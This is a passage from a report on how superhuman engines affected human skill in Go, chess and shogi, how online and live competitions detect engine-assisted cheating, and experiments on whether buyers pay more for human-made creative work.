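Some evidence suggests that players may have improved their openings simply by memorising the engine's. Professionals chose the engine's top move more often after 2017, and younger players' advantage over older ones was larger in matching that move (3.1 percentage points) than in choosing one of the engine's top five moves (1.8 points).

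The gains were also concentrated early in the game. Younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. If both averages describe the same games, the extra improvement on moves 31 to 180 was

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02 points a move

or about a tenth of the figure for the opening. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had more to learn in the opening, where there are more possible moves and they had relied on convention. Memorising would produce the same pattern, because the opening is the only part of the game that players can prepare move by move.

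*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether memorising could explain the whole improvement. It used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021, adjusting for differences between players. Move quality changed little until 2016, then rose sharply.

Human moves still showed the improvement when Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40 per cent that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved. Players could hardly have memorised the right answers there, because by move 21, 99 per cent of games had followed a sequence that appeared in no earlier game in the database. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choice improved too.

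These tests rule out that players were only reciting the engine's games, but not that they were copying in subtler ways. A whole-board position can be new even though each corner follows a sequence both players have memorised, and a player who has memorised the engine's second choice will seem to be thinking independently. Shin and colleagues also graded only the first 60 moves, and a professional game can last more than 200. The improvement probably comes from both memorised patterns and better judgement, in unknown proportions.

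The paper's title attributes the improvement in play to novelty. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made the sequence different from every earlier game. After 2016, these moves came earlier in the game and improved in quality more than other moves did. The table shows average move quality in percentage points, relative to other moves played before superhuman engines arrived.

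| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good. Each game has only one first new move among the 60 or so that Shin and colleagues graded, so these moves directly account for only about 3 per cent of the total improvement. New moves might also help by leading to positions that suit the player, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

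The timing of players' improvement is better evidence of understanding. Anyone could replay AlphaGo's games against Lee from March 2016, but Choi and colleagues found no improvement until players had a program that showed the winning chance of each alternative. Similarly, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concluded that seeing an AI's reasoning seems to help human players, but seeing only its moves may not help much.

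Engines may not have caused every change in professional Go. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured strategic tension, which is how strongly the unsettled fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. Tension in professional games rose most sharply in 2016–2019, but it had been rising since about 2008. They link the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That link is doubtful because Choi and colleagues found no improvement even after Crazy Stone's 2015 release. Something else may already have been changing how professionals played.

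Cerioli and colleagues also found that human error rates in balanced positions still rise through the late middle game, as fights accumulate. Engines' error rates seem to stay low throughout.

### Chess computers as training partners

Chess players began training with machines long before the machines could beat a champion. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in 1977 for about $200, or roughly $1,000 in today's money. Western Europeans could buy one, but Soviet players had to wait until the Iron Curtain fell in 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay to compare players with and without access to the machines. The published study covers more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*. A working paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million games from 1970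 to 2000.

Western chess players improved relative to Soviet players after 1977, and players in the Soviet Union and its successor states caught up somewhat after 1989. The catch-up alone would be weak evidence that training with computers helped, because Soviet players could also travel and meet foreign opponents more easily after 1989. But Gaessler and Piezunka found two patterns that travel would not explain. Only players weaker than the computers of the time improved, and they improved more with White than with Black, which fits the fact that early machines were more useful opponents for someone playing White.

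Players with few chess events nearby gained the most, which suggests that computers replaced human opponents who were hard to find. But players with access to computers were worse at punishing blunders, presumably because the machines did not make the kind of mistakes that tired people make.

Neural-network engines had a less visible effect on the best chess players than Leela had in Go. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, graded 11.6 million moves by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly faster in the late 1990s, when home computers, the internet and strong chess programs spread at the same time. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the quality of the best players' moves. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player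 in terms of style", but a change in style need not improve a player's grades.

The contrast with Go is unsurprising, because chess engines improved over several decades and players could learn from each slightly better version, while Go programs went from amateur strength to superhuman within a few years. The sharp rise in Go is therefore a poor guide to what happens when machines improve slowly.

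### Age and winning in shogi

Yamamura and Hayashi (2022), in *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, studied the results of shogi games rather than the quality of the moves. They divided professional games from 1968 to 2019 into the years before computers mattered, the years of databases and the internet from 1990, and the years of strong engines from 2013. For each period they estimated how the players' ages, ratings and ages at turning professional affected the chance of winning.

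Players won less often as they aged in all three periods, starting at about 20. In the engine period, each extra year of age lowered a player's chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points. The decline was steeper than in earlier periods, but only among players who had turned professional by the age of 20, whom Yamamura and Hayashi regard as the most talented. Among players of the same age, the advantage of having turned professional young became smaller.

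Yamamura and Hayashi think that engines give less talented players access to moves that only the most talented used to find, but that older players struggle to keep up with new strategies. Akira Watanabe, a leading professional, wrote that standard sequences used to take about ten years to become established and now take a day.

This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the findings from Go. Every win is someone else's loss, so we cannot tell from the results whether players as a group improved. There are no records of who used engines, and the third period lasted only seven years. A few exceptionally strong teenagers, such as Fujii Sota, could make older players appear to decline faster. Yamamura and Hayashi also conclude that engines make professionals retire earlier, but they estimated the chance of winning and did not analyse retirement dates.

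### Has the gap between players grown?

In a July 2026 lecture for the tenth anniversary of his match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said that AI had widened the gap in skill between Go players because the top players make better use of it, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol, Ten Years after the AlphaGo Match* (2026). In September he called the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo the difference between heaven and earth and said he would now need a head start to play him, the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported. He added that understanding three out of ten of an engine's moves is enough to make someone a top player.

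Game records mostly show that training with engines narrows the gap between weaker and stronger players. Choi and colleagues found that opening moves improved by up to 49.3 per cent among the weakest fifth of professionals and by up to 44.8 per cent among the strongest tenth. The percentages are close, but the weaker players had been making worse moves to begin with, so the gap narrowed. Gaessler and Piezunka found that access to chess computers also narrowed the gap between players.

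Recent chess results are consistent with this. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) compared games at slow time controls before and after the pandemic. Elo ratings would not change if everyone improved equally, but the paper found that games after the pandemic ended in wins and draws about as often as games between higher-rated players had before it. The difference was larger for lower-rated players, which suggests that they had improved more. The spread of ratings did not generally widen. Better training tools could explain these results, but so could the pandemic itself, because young players kept improving while there were few tournaments in which to raise their ratings.

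Lee could still be right about Go, because Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019 and mostly concern openings, the easiest part of the game to copy. If every professional now knows the engine's openings, the best players may be winning by understanding more of what follows, which would fit Lee's remark about three moves in ten. Shogi professionals may also have split into two groups. In Yamamura and Hayashi's data, ratings for 2018 and 2019 had two peaks instead of one, possibly because some professionals used engines well and others did not. But there are so few professionals that a handful of strong players could produce the smaller peak.

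Lee Sedol's case is poor evidence because he is 43 and retired seven years ago. Nobody seems to have published a good test, which would grade middle-game moves from every year since 2019 and compare top professionals with the rest. The difference between age groups is clearer, with young players gaining more than older ones in both Go and shogi.

### Better play and the number of paid players

The evidence that play has improved, as the aid explanation predicts, is strong for Go and weaker for chess. Go professionals in Korea and Japan are playing better openings than ever before, but the public there has not returned to the game.

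Better play need not create more paid work, partly because players compete for a fixed number of wins. Before 2017, younger Go professionals won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones, and afterwards they won 58.5 per cent. Unless sponsors add prize money, a group that improves takes income from another, and if everyone improves equally, nobody earns more.

No published study seems to link the quality of professionals' moves to their earnings. The prize money of two leading players in 2020 suggests that sponsors can affect earnings more than playing strength does. Shin, then ranked first in the world, won $920,754, while Iyama Yuta of Japan won $1,179,456. Japanese professionals had improved less than Koreans since Leela's release, but newspapers sponsor Japan's leading titles.

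Engines have also replaced practice partners and some paid coaches. Gaessler and Piezunka found that chess players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments, probably because they no longer needed them for practice. Shin has said that professionals used to replay their games together and discuss the mistakes, but that engines made this almost meaningless.

The shogi association admits only four new professionals a year, so better play cannot increase their number, though it might raise their pay if it drew a larger audience. Yamamura and Hayashi argue that engines made professional shogi more popular in a different way, by showing viewers who is ahead, but they give no audience figures.

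## Keeping machines out of human competitions

Professionals study with engines that can run on a phone and could also choose their moves during a game. A contest between humans is therefore worth entering only if the players believe that humans are choosing the moves. Someone who loses an online chess game to a hidden engine has wasted their time, and a poker player has also lost money. Spectators care too, because a brilliant move is impressive only if a person found it.

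Suspicion of cheating can do the same damage as cheating, even when nobody cheats. In the Chess.com article *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, Korley (2025) called cheating an "existential threat" to online prize events and said the same of paranoia about cheating. Organisers have to keep engines out and convince everyone else that they have done so.

### How many cheats the organisers catch

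Chess.com publishes the most complete figures on cheating. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the site closed about 314,000 accounts for cheating between January and March 2025, about 105,000 a month. The site's *Fair Play Update* (2026) for January reported 152,000 closures, and its March 2026 update reported 130,000, including 18 belonging to players with grandmaster or lower titles.

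The accounts closed in January were 0.52 per cent of active users, which implies a total of about 29 million. Someone who played two games a day against random opponents would meet one of the closed accounts about once every three months, and would meet cheats more often if the site misses many of them. Chess.com gives rating points back to players who lost to a cheat. *Speed Chess Championship Continues As 2026 Approaches* (2025) reports that it returned 36.9 million points in October 2025, or about 350 for each account it closed that month.

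The number of accounts closed for cheating depends partly on how hard the site looks for it. Korley attributes a rise in closures among titled players in casual games to staff having more time to review those games.

Poker sites publish much less. In 2019 partypoker announced that it had closed 277 bot accounts over a few months and redistributed about $735,000 to players. GGPoker closed 31 accounts in 2025 after working with the training company GTO Wizard to find players who consulted solvers during play, known as real-time assistance. Its integrity ambassador, Fedor Holz, said these players would also be barred from the live World Series of Poker, which GGPoker owns. But *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* found no official confirmation.

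In a larger case at another site, WPT Global, a player known as Bob did much of the detecting. He reported about 130 suspected bot accounts, according to the blog Poker Academy. The site eventually banned many of them and confiscated their money. It paid Bob about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500 if the reward covered every account, and did not reimburse his losses. The number of accounts is an allegation, but a representative of the site confirmed that it had banned bots and said that refunds usually take three months or more.

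Go associations announce individual cheating cases but do not seem to publish totals. At the Chinese team championship in December 2024, referees making a routine check found that Qin Siyue, a 19-year-old professional, had hidden a phone with an AI program on it under the table (Global Times, *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating*, 2025). The Chinese association banned her for eight years, revoked her rank and annulled her results (Sixth Tone, *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat*, 2025).

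Penalties for cheating online have been lighter. China suspended Liu Ruizhi for one year after he used an AI program in an online qualifier in 2022, according to Global Times. Korea's association suspended a teenage professional for one year in 2020 over an online game. On a Go forum, in *Harsh penalty for using phone*, silviu22 (2025) thought Qin's eight-year penalty was very harsh compared with Korean penalties for similar offences.

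### How statistical detection works

An online site cannot search a player's home, so it relies heavily on statistics. It uses the player's rating to predict how often they should find the engine's preferred move and how much their other moves should weaken their position. It then compares this prediction with the player's actual moves and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

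Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who has advised chess officials on cheating, combines these measures into an index. In the University at Buffalo's *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, he explains that a player who performs exactly as their rating predicts scores 50, and that the standard deviation is 5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2,300 of every 100,000 honest performances will exceed 60, and about three will exceed 70. Regan becomes suspicious only when a score approaches or passes 70.

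A threshold that high protects honest players, but a strong player who consults an engine for one or two moves a game may never come near it.

Statistics are better at estimating how many players in a large field are cheating than at identifying them. The *Chess.com Fair Play Report* on Titled Tuesday, the site's weekly online tournament for titled players, counted the players who did much better than expected and subtracted the number that chance alone would produce. If chance would produce 10 such performances among 400 players and 14 occur, the surplus of four suggests that 1 per cent of the field cheated. Nobody can tell which four of the 14 they were, and accusing all 14 would mean accusing ten innocent players.

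Using this method, Chess.com estimated that the share of players who cheated in each Titled Tuesday was usually above zero but almost always below 2 per cent. In the year to March 2024 it closed the accounts of 1.1 per cent of participants for cheating in the event.

Regan checked the same tournament independently. He reasoned that if many of the lower-rated players in each game were cheating, their average index would be clearly above 50, but he found no average above 50. This is good evidence against rampant cheating but a weak test for cheating at the level Chess.com estimates. If 1 per cent of players cheated and each gained 10 points on the index, the average would rise by only 0.1, and a small bias in Regan's formulas could hide that.

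### Why an accurate test accuses innocent players

Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 players cheat, and that a test catches 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest players. It flags 800 of the 1,000 cheats and 99 of the 99,000 honest players. Of the 899 flags,

99 / 899 ≈ 11 per cent

are wrong. The test makes a mistake about only one honest player in a thousand, but about one in nine of the people it accuses is innocent. The table shows how the result changes with the share of players who cheat, for the same test and 100,000 players.

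| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Flags that are wrong | Unflagged players who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 56% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 800 | 99 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 17% |

The same test is weaker grounds for an accusation when security deters most cheats. At a cheating rate of 0.1 per cent, which may be closer to the rate in live tournaments, more than half the flags are wrong. Officials at live events therefore need physical evidence, such as Qin's phone.

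Chess.com's published appeal figures give only a rough idea of its errors, because the company judges the appeals itself and some innocent people may not appeal. It reviewed about 28,000 appeals in the first quarter of 2025 and granted 0.2 per cent of them, or about 56. If 11 per cent of its closures had been wrong, about 35,000 innocent people would have lost their accounts. The site looks at several kinds of evidence before closing an account, so its error rate is probably far lower than the 11 per cent in the example.

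### Public accusations

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen withdrew from a live tournament in St Louis after losing to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster. Niemann acknowledged cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in a live game. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had admitted.

That October Chess.com published a 72-page report alleging that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 games, according to Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022). The games were online and some were for prize money, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*. Chess.com banned Niemann from the site, and he sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. They settled in August 2023. Chess.com let him play again but stood by its report,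 and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game.

Vladimir Kramnik, who took a world title from Kasparov in 2000, has publicly pursued players he suspected of cheating. From 2023 he posted statistics about named players and called the online tournament Titled Tuesday "Cheating Tuesdays". His targets included Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular streamer, and the Czech grandmaster David Navara. Kramnik says his figures were accurate, nobody carried out the investigations he asked for, and he is not responsible for the conclusions others drew.

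The case file, FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), shows why the experts disagreed with Kramnik, who relied partly on long winning streaks. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found that their streaks were normal. Long streaks are unsurprising given how many games these people play. A player who wins nine games in ten has less than a 1 per cent chance of winning the next 45 in a row, but can expect about four such runs in 5,000 games.

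On 3 July 2026 a three-member FIDE panel unanimously found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying. A majority also found that he had made reckless accusations. The panel asked whether he had adequate grounds for making his suspicions public, which is separate from whether any player had cheated. The chairman dissented on the recklessness charge, arguing that publishing statistics is not an accusation and that other leading players had voiced similar concerns. The panel banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do a year of unpaid service to chess. FIDE's fair play commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

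Suspicion also harmed players in ways that account closure figures do not measure. Navara told FIDE that he had panic attacks and suicidal thoughts and that his rating fell 68 points. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) reports that Naroditsky said in his last livestream that "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions". He died in October 2025 at 29 of an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. The fair play commission did not suggest that the accusations caused his death.

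The dispute has also been expensive for the federation. Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, and he is suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000, according to RIA Novosti's *Date of CAS Hearing on Kramnik's Appeal Announced* (2026).

### Live and online play

Comparing live and online play roughly tests the exclusion explanation, because the rule against machines is much harder to enforce online. Regan says it is commonly agreed that cheating is not widespread in live chess, though Qin's case shows that individuals sometimes cheat at live events. Online, Chess.com closes the accounts of about one in 200 active users each month.

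Online chess has boomed anyway, so people who compete for fun evidently tolerate some engine use by opponents. A player who is beaten by a cheat loses a few minutes and some rating points, which the site may give back. Players may also not notice, since most people who lose to an engine on a low setting, or to someone who uses one sparingly, would think they had met a good player.

Keeping machines out matters much more when there is prize money. For years Chess.com watched some of the players in its prize events over Zoom, which could not give several hundred people private rooms and two cameras each. Since September 2025 every player in these events has had to use Proctor, an application that shows staff the player from the front and back, records sound and lists every program running on the computer. More than 400 people use it in each Titled Tuesday, according to the site's *Fair Play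 Update* (2025) for September.

Korley reports that closures for cheating in prize events then fell by half, and that several of the remaining cases came from events that did not use Proctor. Staff closed six accounts for violations during monitored play, typically because someone else was playing on the account or a person nearby was suggesting moves. They found one case of engine use on Proctor, before it became compulsory. These are Chess.com's figures for its own product, and they exclude any cheating that evaded the cameras. But human helpers seem to have become a bigger problem than engines.

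Human supervision can also fail. During the pandemic the Chinese Go association required every player in its online qualifier to have a supervisor present, and it faulted Liu's supervisors for not doing their job.

Poker should be the hardest of the three games to protect from machines, because a bot's profits come straight from its opponents. Live poker has done better than New Jersey's online poker since solvers went on sale, although online casino games could also explain the difference. Across the three games, it seems that people's preference for human opponents is enough to sustain casual play, while contests for money also need someone to enforce the ban on machines.

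### Proof of human origin in other markets

Workers who want customers to pay extra for human work face the same problem of proof. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that cheap AI output will make verified human work scarcer and more prestigious. They reason that a worker can collect a premium only if buyers can check that the work is human, so whoever controls the checking also controls part of the worker's income. They conclude that governments should treat verification as labour market infrastructure and not as a luxury label. Whether buyers care who made something once they know is a separate question, which experiments can test.

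Customers need to check different things for different kinds of work. A therapist's client wants to know that a person was really paying attention, and a buyer of handmade pottery wants to know that the story of its origin is true. A lawyer's client needs to know who is liable for mistakes. In each case, McGurk and Khachaturov ask whether the human contribution is part of what the customer is buying or incidental to it.

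They want records to show how people did the work and who wrote it, reviewed it and was responsible for it, since most work will involve both humans and machines. They also want workers to be able to move these records between platforms, and outsiders to audit any system that scores how human the work is. Existing tools do not provide such records. Content credentials, which attach a tamper-evident history to a file, can show that someone used AI but not whether a person's judgement mattered, and researchers still dispute how reliably software can detect AI-written text.

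Games are far easier to police than most work. The rules of chess forbid all outside help during play, but not everyone would say a copywriter cheats by asking an AI for ten headlines and rewriting one. Unlike copywriters, chess players also have ratings that predict how well they should play. Players will put up with cameras for a tournament that lasts a few hours. Writing a book takes months, and McGurk and Khachaturov reject continuous monitoring of workers because it would turn verification into surveillance.

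Machine use is also likely to be much more common in other markets than in chess tournaments. The last row of the table applies the same test to a group in which half the people use a machine. Almost everyone it flags is using one, but so are 17 per cent of those who pass, which would make a certificate based on passing worth much less to the buyer.

McGurk and Khachaturov take seriously the objection that sellers will fake authenticity. They expect buyers to rely at first on makers they know personally, and then on certification bodies as imitations improve. Someone has to pay for the certificates. Chess.com pays for Proctor because it needs credible prize events, but a freelance illustrator would have to cover the cost out of any premium for human-made work. McGurk and Khachaturov concede that low-paid workers, including many in care, may be least able to afford certification.

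They also warn that a platform could keep the premium for itself by controlling who counts as human. Chess.com already has much of that power over online players, because it hosts the games, runs the tests and decides the appeals.

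## Experiments on what people pay for human involvement

Proof that a person did the work helps the worker only if buyers will pay more for human work. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for an AI-generated equivalent. But when experimenters ask people to spend real money, the premium for human work often shrinks, and in several experiments it disappears.

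### How to measure willingness to pay

A buyer's willingness to pay is the most the buyer would give for a good. People who are only asked about it can exaggerate without consequence, and people who haggle have a reason to understate it. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a method that avoids both problems by letting chance set the price. The buyer states a maximum, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is below the maximum, the buyer gets the good at the drawn price. Otherwise the buyer keeps the money.

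The best strategy is to state the true maximum. Suppose that playing a game is worth 40 cents to a buyer and that the price can be anything up to a dollar. A buyer who states 60 cents may draw a price of 50 and have to pay it for something worth 40. A buyer who states 20 cents may draw a price of 30 and miss a bargain. If the good is worth *v* dollars and the buyer states *b*, the average gain is

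*vb* − *b*²/2

which is largest when *b* = *v*. In the example, the buyer gains 8 cents on average by stating 40 cents, and 6 cents by stating either 20 or 60.

The penalty for a wrong answer is small, so individual answers are noisy. Overstating by 5 cents costs an eighth of a cent on average, so someone who wanted to show support for human work could do so almost for free.

Some experiments instead use a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Again, a bid determines whether the bidder buys but not the price.

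### A market in which people compete with AI

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in which human designers and an AI sold computer games to the same buyers. The market therefore resembled a chess tournament open to engines. Between July and early September 2026, they ran three studies with 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 games.

The 296 participants in the first study came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each designed three games, each based on a plain black-and-white game such as falling blocks. For each game, they gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions for rewriting it, and played the new version before asking for more changes. The same people then acted as buyers. They tried a stranger's game and the plain game it was based on, and stated the most they would pay to play the stranger's version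 instead of the plain one for at least a minute. The designer earned the amount the buyer stated.

For the AI's games, a language model received the plain game and a standard instruction to make it more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one message to the same coding agent and could not play the result or ask for changes, which put it at a disadvantage.

Amateurs might be easy for the AI to beat, so Conlon and Schwardmann also recruited 180 people with creative jobs to design games. Of these, 51 worked in video games, 70 were graphic designers and 59 made online content. Another 549 people, who had not designed any games, then valued four games each. The pool contained 503 games by the professionals, 388 by the amateurs and 297 by the AI.

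In the first study, buyers would pay $0.47 on average for a game by the AI and $0.37 for one by an amateur. In the third, buyers valued the professionals' games 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's.

| | Amateurs | Professionals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of instruction per game | 60 | 89 | 235 |
| Price the designers predicted | $0.52 | $0.55 | – |
| Average willingness to pay | $0.37 | $0.35 | $0.47 |
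| Quality compared with the AI's games, in standard deviations | −0.34 | −0.21 | 0 |

The quality ratings are a better comparison than the prices because they all come from the third study. The professionals' $0.35 comes from buyers in the third study, while the other two prices come from the first.

The buyers rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished, although people often expect humans to know better than a machine what other humans like. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that thinking up ideas is tiring for people but easy for an AI, which would fit the length of its instructions.

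The AI's games led the human-designed ones at every level of willingness to pay above the lowest tenth, although not all of those differences were statistically significant. No group of outstanding human designers appeared at the top, even though the human games came from hundreds of different designers and the AI games came from one model given the same prompt every time.

Two-thirds of the designers watched the AI design a game and then designed more of their own. Their later games were more fun, creative and polished, much as Go professionals played better openings after studying with engines, but they still sold for less than the AI's games. Go professionals can win prize money with what they learn because tournament rules exclude engines, whereas these designers had to compete with the AI they had learned from.

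The designers did not expect this. Before watching the AI, amateurs predicted that its game would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Their pride in their own work then fell slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, a drop of borderline statistical significance. Most had enjoyed the job, and at the start of a task they would have given up an average of 41 cents to be allowed to do it. Lee Sedol described a similar loss after AlphaGo, though there was still demand for his play.

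### Telling buyers who made the game

Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear evidence that buyers pay extra for a game when they know a human designed it. They told some buyers who had designed each game and told others nothing. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than human games among buyers who did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more among those who did. The p-value for the difference between these two amounts was 0.79, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 79 per cent of the time if the information had no effect.

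The buyers who were told nothing could not tell who had designed the games, putting the chance of a human designer at 59.3 per cent for the AI's games and 58.2 per cent for the human ones. The buyers who were told who the designer was had paid attention, since they remembered correctly for 92.8 per cent of games. Some of them also learned that their money would go to the human designer, and that made no difference either.

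The null result rules out a large premium for human design but not a modest one. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 cents, so knowing that a human designed the game could have raised what buyers would pay for it by up to about 7 cents, or roughly a fifth. In the first study alone, the AI's lead fell from 11.8 cents to 7.5 when buyers knew the designer. A preference for humans would predict a drop, but chance could easily explain this one (p = 0.33). Informed buyers still paid significantly more for the AI's games, so any premium was too small to close the gap.

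The quality of the game mattered far more. A game that buyers rated one standard deviation better overall fetched about 15 cents more.

Conlon and Schwardmann list several limits of their study. The sums were small, buyers played for about a minute, and designers worked for minutes instead of weeks. Buyers and designers were strangers, and a buyer who knew the designer might have cared more. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the findings to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with superstars, such as music and books.

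The prices are also unrealistically high. At 37 cents a minute, an hour of play would cost $22, which few people would pay for a modified falling-blocks game. This has little effect on the comparison between the AI and humans, because buyers used the same scale for both.

A more serious limit for anyone interested in craft is that the humans did very little. The AI agent wrote all the code, and an amateur contributed about 60 words of instructions per game. Buyers who were told that a game was human-designed learned that a participant had worked with an AI on it. Someone who pays extra for a hand-thrown bowl might see nothing comparable in either kind of game. The experiment is a good test of whether buyers value having a human in charge of an AI, and much future work may be done that way, but it is weak evidence on whether they value human skill and effort.

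### What people like and what they pay for

Older research found clearer signs that people value human work. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* cites Thorstein Veblen's 1899 comparison of a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy. He argued that people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which it was, even if they could see no difference, partly because it displays wealth. Conlon and Schwardmann cite three modern studies in this tradition, including one on art by Bellaiche and colleagues (2023). Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) described a "handmade effect" in what consumers find attractive. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) found that the preference for human over robotic labour is stronger for symbolic goods, which people buy partly for what they express.

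The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art* describes the art study, in which two groups of 150 people rated 30 AI-generated pictures. The experimenters randomly labelled the pictures as human or AI work, so any difference in ratings had to come from the label. People gave higher ratings to pictures they believed a human had made, including for how much the pictures were worth, though they were rating that worth rather than paying for the pictures.

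Experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued art less when it had an AI label, even if the AI had only assisted a human artist. They gave the artist more credit if they had first considered art that an AI made alone.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured ratings and payments in the same people. They gave 654 Americans a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. They led half the readers to believe that Brown was the author and told the other half that ChatGPT was. They stopped everyone partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes each would spend copying out text for it. A random draw set the amount of money or time required, as in the method above.

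Readers who knew that an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than other readers did, and ratings fell most for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. Yet the two groups offered nearly the same amount of money and work, differing by at most 0.2 cents and three seconds. Abel and Johnson could rule out an effect on payment larger than 0.18 standard deviations.

Afterwards, 36.6 per cent of the readers said they would pay more for human writing. Most of them thought it more meaningful, and almost two-thirds cared about writers' livelihoods. These readers rated the story half a standard deviation lower if they believed an AI had written it, but the label made no detectable difference to what they would pay.

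Their ratings may have been sincere. A reader can find a story less authentic because of its author and still want to know how it ends. A rating is a judgement of the work, while a payment depends on what the buyer expects to get out of it. If ratings and payments can differ this easily, surveys in which most people promise to pay more for human work are poor forecasts of what human workers will earn.

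The experiment might still understate how much authorship matters. Readers were already in the middle of the story when they had to pay, and knowing the author may matter more to someone choosing which book to open. They also chose in private, so people who buy human-made work to show others what they value, as Veblen's spoon owners did, would have had no reason to do so here.

### When people do not know who made a picture

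Most pictures and texts carry no reliable label, so people often have to guess whether a human or AI made them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analysed 542,208 guesses by 11,123 people in an online test with 50 pictures, 24 by humans and 26 by AI. The two pictures that people most often named as their favourite were both by AI. Even the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI-made pictures as their favourites.

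People's favourites tended to be pictures they believed a human had made. One explanation is that believing in a human artist makes a picture more enjoyable. Another is that people who like a picture conclude that a human must have made it, because they expect AI pictures to be bad. If the second is right, the belief adds no value to the picture and would weaken as people learned how good AI pictures can be.

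A more direct test is to tell people who made a picture and then auction it. Lane, Pickard and Walker reported in *No Silver Lining* (2025) that consumers in laboratory art auctions were indifferent between human and AI production. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) is a plan for a larger experiment to test the effect of the label alone. The experimenters would first show people unlabelled pictures and keep only those that viewers cannot classify as human or AI-made. They would then match human and AI pictures by the price that viewers say they would pay. Finally, groups of four would bid with £12 each in ten second-price auctions, only one of which counts. Some bidders would know that every picture is AI-generated, and others that every picture is human-made. A parallel experiment would use haiku printed on mugs.

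With 252 people per group, this design should usually detect a difference in bids of a quarter of a standard deviation, which was about 58 pence in the earlier laboratory auctions. The experimenters predicted that the AI label would lower bids, although their earlier auctions had not shown this effect. In July, TUHH's *A Silver Lining?* (2026), a notice from the Hamburg University of Technology, announced a paper on two kinds of goods but gave no results.

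### Paying for something that others cannot have

The strongest experimental support for the idea that people pay more for human involvement comes from goods that only one person can own. This work builds on Imas and Madarász (2023), who argue in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* that people want a thing more when others want it and cannot get it.

In their first experiment, 118 people had the chance to buy a specially designed T-shirt under the random-price method. In some sessions the experimenter rolled a die to choose a few people who could not buy. The median willingness to pay was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some could not, and the mean rose by nearly 50 per cent. The T-shirt was the same in both cases, and the exclusion was openly random, so it gave no information about the shirt's quality.

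A later experiment tested whether the value of exclusive ownership depends on how much other people want the thing. Buyers would pay more for an art print as the number of people who might be barred from owning it increased, but not if they knew that those people wanted it less than they did.

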